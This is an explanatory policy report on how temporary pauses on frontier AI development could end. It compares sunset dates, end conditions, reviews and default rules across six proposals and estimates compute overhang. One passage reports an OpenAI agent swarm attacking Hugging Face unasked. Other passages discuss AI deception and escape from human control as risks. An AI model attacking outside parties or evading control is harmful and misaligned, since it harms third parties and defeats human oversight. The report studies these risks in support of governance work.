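# Expiry dates and end conditions in temporary AI pauses

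## What a temporary AI pause is and how it can end

A temporary AI pause halts or strictly limits the development of more capable frontier AI, and is meant to end. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems and the work that extends them. A legislature could impose a pause by statute, several states could agree on one by treaty, and a company can pause its own work unilaterally. The drafters must decide what has to stop and how the pause ends. It may end on a set date, when a condition is met, or when a named body decides, and the choice affects how laboratories, governments and lobbyists behave well before it ends.

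### What stops and what carries on

Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on an enormous body of text and other data. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) so that the model predicts the data a little better. Developers call this initial stage pretraining; in later stages they shape the model's conduct and teach it particular skills. The chips, data centres and electricity are together called compute. Legislators have begun to use the cost of compute to define which systems a rule covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, applies only to those that cost over $100 million to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

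A finished model also needs compute to answer its customers, which engineers call inference or serving. A pause on development doesn't have to restrict serving, so people can keep using today's models while nobody trains a better one. But many chips can be used for both training and serving. A company that buys chips to serve its customers during a pause could use them for training the day the pause ends. Researchers call such a stock of chips a compute overhang.

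A company can postpone a large training run and still do research, such as testing new methods on small models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did roughly this in November 2026, when it put off one pretraining run by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thought slightly too low. If he is anywhere near right, a pause that forbids only large training runs would delay dangerous capabilities far less than one that also forbids research.

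### Why pauses became a live question in 2026

Public calls for a pause go back to 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

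AI's growing part in AI research changed his mind about speed. A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up the building of its successor, which is better at the same work and speeds up the next round further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself. At that rate, a one-month pause holds back as much progress as a two-month pause would have a year earlier.

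The estimate covers one company and one class of task, and it concerns AI that helps human researchers. Amodei himself says AI cannot yet achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involved. In June the analyst Holger Mueller objected, in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), that nobody had shown the process happening in the real world and that a shortage of training capacity would hold it back. METR's finding weakens his objection when applied to partial acceleration, but not when applied to full recursive self-improvement.

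Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

### Pause, slowdown and permanent ban

In a slowdown, development continues at a lower rate. Amodei calls his version "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training. One measure he favours is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company may not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Lifland modelled such a rule on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation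 of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, both medians of wide distributions. Lawmakers may loosen or tighten a slowdown of this sort, but it has no restart date because development never stops.

A permanent ban has no restart date either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts Amodei's plan with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

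These categories overlap. A pause whose condition nobody can meet is effectively a ban, and a pause that regulators lift in many small steps comes to resemble a slowdown. A proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is hard to classify. He has proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

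### Dates, conditions, reviews and the default rule

A sunset clause ends a pause on a stated date unless lawmakers renew it. American legislators have considered a fixed term in AI law for a different purpose. A draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden state AI rules for three years.

An end condition is something that must be true, such as proof of safety, before anyone lifts the pause. Lifland's stated goal has this form, since he wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, so the text needs to name the judge and describe the evidence that would suffice.

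In a review, a named body meets at a set time and decides whether to lift, extend or change the pause. Anthropic's delay works this way on a small scale. The company planned to begin pretraining in January 2027 and said it would wait longer if safety progress fell short.

Each way of ending a pause has a default rule, which determines what happens if nobody acts. The pause lapses under a sunset clause but continues under an end condition. A review is compatible with either result, so careless drafting can leave the default unclear. Suppose a statute provides only that a panel "shall review the pause after 24 months". If the panel splits evenly, the pause presumably continues indefinitely because nothing in the statute ends it, even if legislators thought they were voting for a two-year measure.

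### One 24-month pause under four endings

A hypothetical pause starts on 1 January 2027. It bans training any model more capable than the best existing one, as well as research towards that aim, but it doesn't restrict running models for users. Four versions of the text differ only in the final clause, which sets how the pause ends. The first version ends it on 31 December 2028. The second continues it until a regulator certifies that developers can keep the next generation of models under control, which the drafters expect to take about 24 months. The third and fourth have a panel decide at month 24 whether the pause should continue. If the panel makes no decision, the pause ends under the third version and continues under the fourth.

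| Situation | Sunset date | End condition | Review, lapse by default | Review, continuation by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have good evidence of safety by month 15 | Pause runs nine more months, unless lawmakers repeal it | Pause ends once the regulator certifies | Pause ends at month 24 | Panel lifts the pause at month 24 |
| Everyone agrees at month 24 that the evidence is inadequate | Lawmakers must pass an extension | Pause continues | Panel must vote to extend | Pause continues |
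| Experts disagree at month 24 and no majority forms | Pause lapses | Pause continues | Pause lapses | Pause continues |

Competent officials can reach a sensible result under any of the four texts when the evidence is clear, though under the sunset date and the reviews, the pause lasts nine months longer than needed if safety is established early. If experts disagree, the default alone determines the outcome.

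As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance of adequate evidence by month 24, and a 50% chance that the responsible body deadlocks instead of acting as the evidence warrants. If the pause lapses by default, there is a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that a deadlock lets development restart without adequate evidence. If the pause continues by default, that error disappears, but there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that a deadlock prolongs the pause despite adequate evidence. If the chance of adequate evidence is 60% instead, these figures become 20% and 30%, respectively.

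Either default can lead to an error, so the choice depends on how bad each error is. On the original numbers, lapse is the better default only if a needless extension does more than one and a half times the harm of a premature restart. Supporters of pauses would call that absurd, because they count a possible catastrophe among the harms of restarting too soon. Critics put more weight on the diseases that AI might have helped to cure and the risk that an authoritarian state that never paused takes the lead. The choice also depends on how easily each error can be reversed. If a panel that deadlocks at month 24 votes again every six months with the same even odds, it needs two further votes on average and lifts a needless pause about twelve months late. A premature restart is harder to reverse, because even if a company deletes a model, its staff will still know how they made it.

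The calculation makes all four versions look better than they are, because it assumes that the body decides correctly whenever it decides, and it leaves out everything that interested parties do in the preceding 24 months.

### Why the ending matters from the first day

One objection to a fixed expiry date is that it invites preparation and lobbying during the pause, followed by a surge of development when the pause ends. Under the sunset version, a company knows the end date from the start. If a data centre takes 18 months to build, the company can order one in month 6 and have it ready when the pause ends. It can also collect promising methods and plan its first training run in detail without breaking a rule. Every competitor can do the same, so they all begin at once on 1 January 2029. Lobbyists know the date too, and can save their money and attention for the months when lawmakers must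 decide whether to renew the pause.

Under an end condition, the same directors cannot tell whether the data centre will be usable for training in month 24 or month 60. They have less reason to stockpile, and more reason to pay for safety research if its success would bring the restart forward. That incentive lasts only while they believe the research can succeed. Directors who conclude that no evidence will satisfy the regulator may press for repeal or move the work to another country, and a government that reaches the same conclusion may restart in secret. The objection to end conditions is therefore that they may never be met, and that people who expect this will stop cooperating long before anyone knows whether they are right.

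Whether a temporary pause can end depends a lot on how its end condition is worded. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce risks to zero, though the right choices can make them very small. A pause "until proven safe", read literally, would then never end, so a workable condition has to specify how small a risk is small enough.

People also disagree about how long the safety work will take, which affects when a pause should expire. Amodei hopes for great gains from a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the research. A 24-month pause would fit Amodei's estimate fairly well, but by Lifland's estimate it would expire with most of the work undone.

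### The debate in December 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the means to slow development if needed, not for a pause, and they disagreed about even that. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

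Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now. President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to rivalry with China. Yet earlier that summer, his administration had kept two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another model, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Trump seems to oppose a general slowdown, but not every restriction.

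On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, outlining legislation. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious about a deal. On 3 December White House officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord and set deadlines of 31 December and 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The deadlines concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, and none of them limits the pace of development.

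Congress may take a different line. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties are floating measures that range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. If Congress did enact a pause, a later Congress would need the same two-thirds to overcome a veto, whether it wanted to renew a pause about to lapse or repeal one that continued by default.

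## What current proposals say about their own end

Six proposals cover most of the ways a halt on frontier AI could end: two open letters, a draft treaty, a scenario that its authors recommend to governments, and two bills, one in Westminster and one in Washington. Anyone applying such a text needs to know what triggers the end, who decides that the trigger has occurred and by what vote, what happens by default, and roughly what developers may do on the first day afterwards.

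### Endings tied to a date

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for "at least 6 months", with no maximum. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, published the open letter, which has collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but they did not specify who would judge that when the six months ran out. Because they addressed the laboratories directly, each laboratory would have decided for itself when to resume, without a vote or a common default rule. They hoped that laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, which would presumably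 have applied as soon as training resumed.

Nine days after the letter appeared, the institute dropped the words "at least" and described it in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) as a call for a pause "for 6 months", though it warned that the signatories might not share every view in the FAQs. In September it marked the half-year with a page entitled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No major laboratory had paused, so there was no pause to expire, but the title suggests that many people would have treated the minimum term as an end date if the laboratories had complied.

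The signatories wrote that if the laboratories refused, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", but their non-binding letter did not specify how long it should last. Three years later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted that line in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support a bill to halt the building of data centres.

Plan A has a much later end date. *AI 2040*, written by members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends the plan in the form of a scenario. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040, when superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work) arrives. Without the two governments' intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so the plan delays it by ten years,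 the last five of which are the pause.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), AI 2040 argues that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause, with the treaty it favors, which would let research on aligning and controlling AI continue. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, people use the decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, had already dismissed the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

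Scenario writers can pick the restart year because they also decide how the research turns out. Negotiators don't control the results, so their treaty would have to make clear whether 2040 was a sunset date or only the year by which they expected to meet an end condition.

Because only two governments are involved, the default rule decides what happens when they disagree. If both must agree to extend the pause, either can end it in 2040 by refusing. If restarting requires both to agree, either can prolong the pause, and a government that had fallen behind might do so to gain time. The restart would also take place in a very different economy, since in the scenario only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

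### Endings tied to safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a second open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets no end date. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must reach a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and under control, and the public must strongly support it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press page now dated March 2026, gives the full wording.

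The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary for lifting the prohibition, but not sufficient. A government could keep the prohibition even after scientists agreed and the public approved, without contradicting the statement. The institute's press release uses "until" instead, which suggests that the prohibition ends once the conditions hold. The press release also requires the technology to be "reliably safe and controllable", whereas the statement requires scientists to agree that development will be safe, and they could be wrong.

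Some signatories hope to see the conditions met, while others would rather nobody built superintelligence at all. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, explained what scientists would have to work out to advance safely towards superintelligence. But the actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" to pursue it, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari considered it "completely unnecessary". A signatory who agrees with Fry has little reason to help meet the conditions, and could oppose lifting the prohibition even after everyone else thought the conditions had been met.

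The statement is a single sentence, with no judge, voting rule or plan for what happens after the prohibition ends. The prohibition would continue by default. The institute published a national poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. A similar poll could measure public buy-in, but the signatories set no percentage and did not specify which countries' public would count. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so companies could keep training stronger models up to that point.

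Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, have drafted a treaty with a similar purpose but a much wider reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would postpone superintelligence until "proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", which the researchers think could take decades.

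The proposal also describes the end of the halt in other ways. In one place the halt lasts until development "can proceed without these risks", in another until "catastrophic risks are mitigated", and in a third for as long as it takes "to solve critical alignment challenges". The risks listed include geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors, as well as AI that escapes human control. All three phrases come from the explanation of the agreement, not its articles, and each would work differently as a clause.

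Suppose by 2045 researchers can reliably make a superintelligent system obey its operators, but a terrorist group could still order one to design a pathogen. The halt would end if it depended on alignment alone, but continue if development had to be free of every risk on the list. If the parties only had to mitigate the risks, they would have to decide how much mitigation was enough.

Scher and colleagues propose that an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, run the agreement, and that a technical body coordinate the restrictions and inspections. They want as few parties as possible to have a say over changes, so that the council can respond quickly. With only two members, a majority vote would have to be unanimous, so either government could block a change unless the text gave the other a casting vote. If the two disagreed about whether the risks were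 under control, the halt would presumably continue. The choice between majority and unanimity would start to matter once a third country joined.

The council could lift the halt in stages, because much of it consists of numerical limits that the parties may change after the agreement takes effect. The limits are set in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. Raising the upper limit to 10²⁵ would allow runs ten times larger, which would be a partial restart. But the parties might have to lower the limit just to hold capabilities steady, since better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

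The draft also restricts research, but only if it advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This leaves room for the alignment research that the end of the pause depends on, although some of it may be hard to separate from restricted research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. People could keep using existing AI, but researchers would be limited to existing models and small new ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the proposed limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale, even to study how to control it.

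No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also agree with critics that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse.

### An ending tied to a new regulator

The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI. The end of the pause depends on the creation of a regulator. On 3 September 2026, in a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause until a new federal body was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill they introduced later that month apparently set a stricter test. The Standard's *Democrat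 calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause that lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is "fully staffed" and has set the required safety rules.

Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, or deploy one that was not already on the market. This threshold is ten times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a company could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 under the bill but not under the treaty.

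Government departments seldom fill every post, so a court that took "fully staffed" literally might never find that the pause had ended. A looser reading would leave the timing largely to the executive, although the Senate must confirm the president's nominee to head a cabinet department and Congress must fund the rest of the staff. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to end it by filling them quickly and having the department issue undemanding rules, whether or not anyone had learned to control stronger models. Sanders and Casar would give the department a board of independent experts, but the board would only advise. According to their summary, no vote ends the pause, and it continues by default as long as the department lacks its rules.

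The head of the department would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. Unless the law limited the direction of those adjustments, an official could exempt many models from the pause by raising the threshold, without declaring the pause over. Drafters would also need to settle whether the pause resumes or ends for good if a court strikes down the department's rules a month after they take effect.

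Sanders has presented the bill as a way to make companies keep their word. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office recalled that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond its ability to operate safely, unless it had safeguards in place. OpenAI's promise would let development resume once those safeguards existed, whereas the bill would let it resume once the regulator and its rules existed, so the bill's effect on safety would depend on what the rules required.

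As soon as the pause ended, developers would enter a licensing system. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, they would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and further approval to deploy them. A government department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Some individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

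The ban on superintelligence would stay in force, so its definition determines how far developers could go after the pause ended. In the summary of 3 September, superintelligence included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The Standard describes the introduced version as covering AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities became unacceptable. If they decided that the next generation of models had already reached that point, the permanent ban would still block work on those models after the pause ended.

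Sanders has also sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The text his office published would bar companies from building new data centres until Congress enacted legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". It is easier to tell whether Congress has passed a law than whether a department is fully staffed, but people could still dispute whether a weak law safeguarded the public. If Congress could not agree on a law, the moratorium would continue.

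Sanders introduced the superintelligence bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the proposal was unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Both bills will die if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January. According to TechRadar, Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to make a pause their top priority from the first day. Once the pause is over, Sanders and Casar want to require companies to get a license before they release new models, but the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out such mandatory licensing.

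### A ban with no ending

The British bill has no provision for ending its main prohibition. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten-minute-rule motion, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

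ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would take effect three months after royal assent. It has no expiry date, no condition for lifting the ban and no scheduled review of whether to keep it. The ban would therefore continue unless Parliament passed another Act to end it, which would need only an ordinary majority. Sobel may have introduced a slightly different version, but the definition of superintelligence that Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted in September matches the draft almost word for word.

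The ban would also reach much of today's frontier work. Trying to develop superintelligence would be a crime, and the draft treats any activity designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills" as such an attempt. These skills include, without meaningful human direction, breaking into computer networks or obtaining money. A separate clause prohibits work towards AI that does AI research with substantial autonomy. A company accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not defend itself by showing it had followed a voluntary safety code. Even strong evidence that a system was controllable would therefore not make its development lawful.

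Ministers could relax parts of the regime, but the prohibitions would remain. The Home Secretary would set the precautions that ordinary AI developers must take, review the reasoning behind them at least every six months, and explain why they were no stricter than necessary. Changes to those precautions would use the negative procedure, under which a regulation stands unless Parliament votes against it. The draft also requires the Home Secretary to list four precursor skills and allows others to be added, but it gives no express power to remove the original four.

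ControlAI did draft detailed end conditions for one much narrower power. If an AI system's skills came close to a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction ordering its developer to stop. The direction would lapse after six months at most. To renew it for up to another six months, the Home Secretary would have to review it, conclude that the danger and the need for the direction persisted, and give Parliament written reasons. Parliament would not vote on the renewal, and the draft sets no limit on the number of renewals. Drafters of a pause could adapt this clause, since it specifies who decides on renewal, what test they must apply and how long the direction can last, and makes it lapse by default.

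The ban's lack of such a clause seems deliberate, since the draft's stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence. The draft also requires the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and lists what the treaty should contain, including inspections and a way for other countries to join, but nothing about how the prohibition might end. Sobel told the Commons that the ban was justified because nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. If somebody found out how, his argument would weaken, but the ban would stay in force until Parliament changed the law.

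The bill probably won't become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. Little further progress was likely without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel also had a more immediate purpose. He wrote that the bill would compel the government to reckon with the threat, and he wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

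### The six endings compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Vote | If nobody acts | First day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months pass | Each laboratory, in practice | None | No common rule | Training resumes, ideally under shared safety protocols |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | None specified | Prohibition continues | No plan |
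| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Mitigation of the risks, which they word in several ways | Executive Council, at first the US and China | In effect, both founding members must agree | Halt presumably continues | Parties could raise the computing limits in steps |
| Plan A | Restart in 2040 | US and Chinese governments | Agreement between the two | Depends on how a treaty uses the date | Development resumes towards superintelligence |
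| Sanders–Casar bill | New department has its staff and safety rules | The department, with the president and Congress controlling its staffing | None in the sponsors' summary | Pause continues | Companies need licences; ban on superintelligence remains |
| Sobel bill, ControlAI's draft | None | Parliament | Ordinary majority for a new Act | Ban continues | No plan |

The proposals differ on who would decide that a pause should end. Scher and colleagues assign this to a governing council, and Sanders and Casar assign it to a department. Plan A requires two governments to agree. Under Sobel's bill, Parliament would decide, but only because it can repeal any law. The Statement on Superintelligence names no one, so if some scientists announced a consensus and others denied it, nobody would have the authority to settle the matter.

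The safety conditions are the least precise. Neither "broad scientific consensus" nor "proper mitigation efforts" comes with a threshold, so a drafter who borrowed either phrase would have to add a testable one. Sanders and Casar have the most concrete plan for the restart, because companies would know which approvals they needed. Plan A is the only one of the six proposals with a restart year.

The triggers that are easiest to recognise require the least evidence of safety. Six months can pass, or a department can hire its staff and publish its rules, without anyone learning to control a stronger model. A legislator could combine the American department with the condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, so that the pause ended when the department found a broad scientific consensus. The department would then decide whether the condition had been met, but the law would still have to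 specify which scientists to consult and how many of them had to agree.

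## Estimating the computing power and methods waiting at the restart

However a pause ends, developers will probably restart with more chips than they had when they stopped (the compute overhang) and with methods that researchers have found but not yet used in a frontier model (the algorithmic overhang). In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman suggested measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. A rough estimate needs only simple arithmetic, but for a long pause, small differences in the assumptions can change it more than tenfold.

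### Compute after 12, 24 and 60 months

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, in line with the growth of training runs since the early 2010s. At that rate, developers would restart with 4 times their original compute after a 12-month pause, 16 times after 24 months and about 1,000 times after 60 months.

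Research would speed up by less, because researchers need time to think of experiments and to learn from each one before designing the next. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. After pauses of 12, 24 and 60 months, research would restart at 2, 4 and 32 times its earlier speed. In general, if the stock of compute grows by a factor of g each year, a pause of T years multiplies research speed by g^(T/2).

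Six months may be too short a doubling time for this purpose. Training runs grew partly because developers ran them for longer and used more of their existing chips, neither of which adds to the stock of chips available when a pause ends. The computing power of the largest AI clusters has grown by about 2.5 times a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by 2.25 times a year from March 2025 to December 2027.

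| Length of pause | Stock if it doubles every six months | Research speed | Stock if it grows 2.5 times a year | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 60 months | 1,024 times | 32 times | 98 times | 9.9 times |

The square root is also open to question. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (a burst of recursive self-improvement) about five times faster. The square root gives a factor of about three. Forethought applied the higher figure to Plan A, the US–China deal in AI 2040, which restrains progress in methods from about 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a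 further hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the square root, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040.

Companies would have bought most of these chips without a pause, but a pause gives developers more of them by the time they reach a given level of capability. This lets developers recover some of the lost time. Gan's equations can illustrate this with a stretch of development that needs 18 months at full speed and begins after a 12-month pause. If compute doubles every six months throughout, the laboratory finishes in month 23 instead of month 30, so the pause delays the end by only about five months. At the restart, the laboratory works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause. By the end, this advantage has shrunk to about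 35%, because compute would also have grown during the 18 months of development without a pause.

### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The growth rates above come from years without a pause. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger argued that a ban on AI progress would probably also slow the growth of compute. AI companies are among the main customers for graphics processors and the only customers for some more specialised chips. Investors would also have reason to doubt that the ban was temporary, and could quickly put their money elsewhere. Heninger thought the money might return soon after a ban ended, but that it would take longer to replace the people who had left the field or never entered it.

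Customer demand could sustain the orders. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that video gamers were paying for graphics chips long before AI laboratories were, and expected demand for running existing models to keep growing even if nobody trained larger ones.

A pause would also free some chips to meet that demand. Kokotajlo guessed, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that frontier companies use about half their compute for research and training. If a company moved that half to serving users, it could handle twice as many requests without buying more chips. It would soon be buying again if demand doubled within six months, but if doubling took three years, a 24-month pause could pass with hardly any new orders, apart from data centres already under construction.

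A drafter should therefore try a lower growth rate too. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it reaches 2.25 times its starting size after a 24-month pause, and research restarts 1.5 times as fast. The realistic rate depends partly on the pause's wording, because a pause that lets companies sell more of today's AI gives them a reason to keep building.

### Adding better methods

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk, defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. In its example, one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. Current estimates put this efficiency gain at about three to six times a year, with very wide margins of error.

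Multiplying these figures by the growth in chips, effective compute after 12 months would be between 7.5 times (2.5 × 3) and 24 times (4 × 6) its starting level. After 24 months, it would be between 56 and 576 times, and after 60 months between about 24,000 and 8 million times. The five-year range is too wide to be much use for planning. Even the shorter ranges indicate only how large the first training run could be, measured by the methods in use when the pause began. Gan's square-root formula applies to physical compute and isn't meant for effective compute.

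The product also assumes that researchers improve their methods as fast during a pause as before it. That may be nearly true if the law forbids only large training runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, proposes a much stricter rule. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Even then, the AI Futures Project expected engineers to find more efficient ways to run models, so each chip could do more at the restart.

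Safety research can also add to the methods. In another of its proposals, the AI Futures Project would require companies to use 25% of their compute for safety research and publish the results. It assumed in its calculations that this work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research.

The estimate also depends on how much progress in methods requires large experiments, because some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that large experiments account for two-thirds of the annual gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that a pause forbids them. Annual progress of 3 times would fall to 1.4 times, and progress of 6 times would fall to 1.8 times. Over 24 months, methods would improve by a factor of 2 to 3.3 instead of 9 to 36. Developers would also need time after the restart to find out which small-scale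 discoveries worked at full size.

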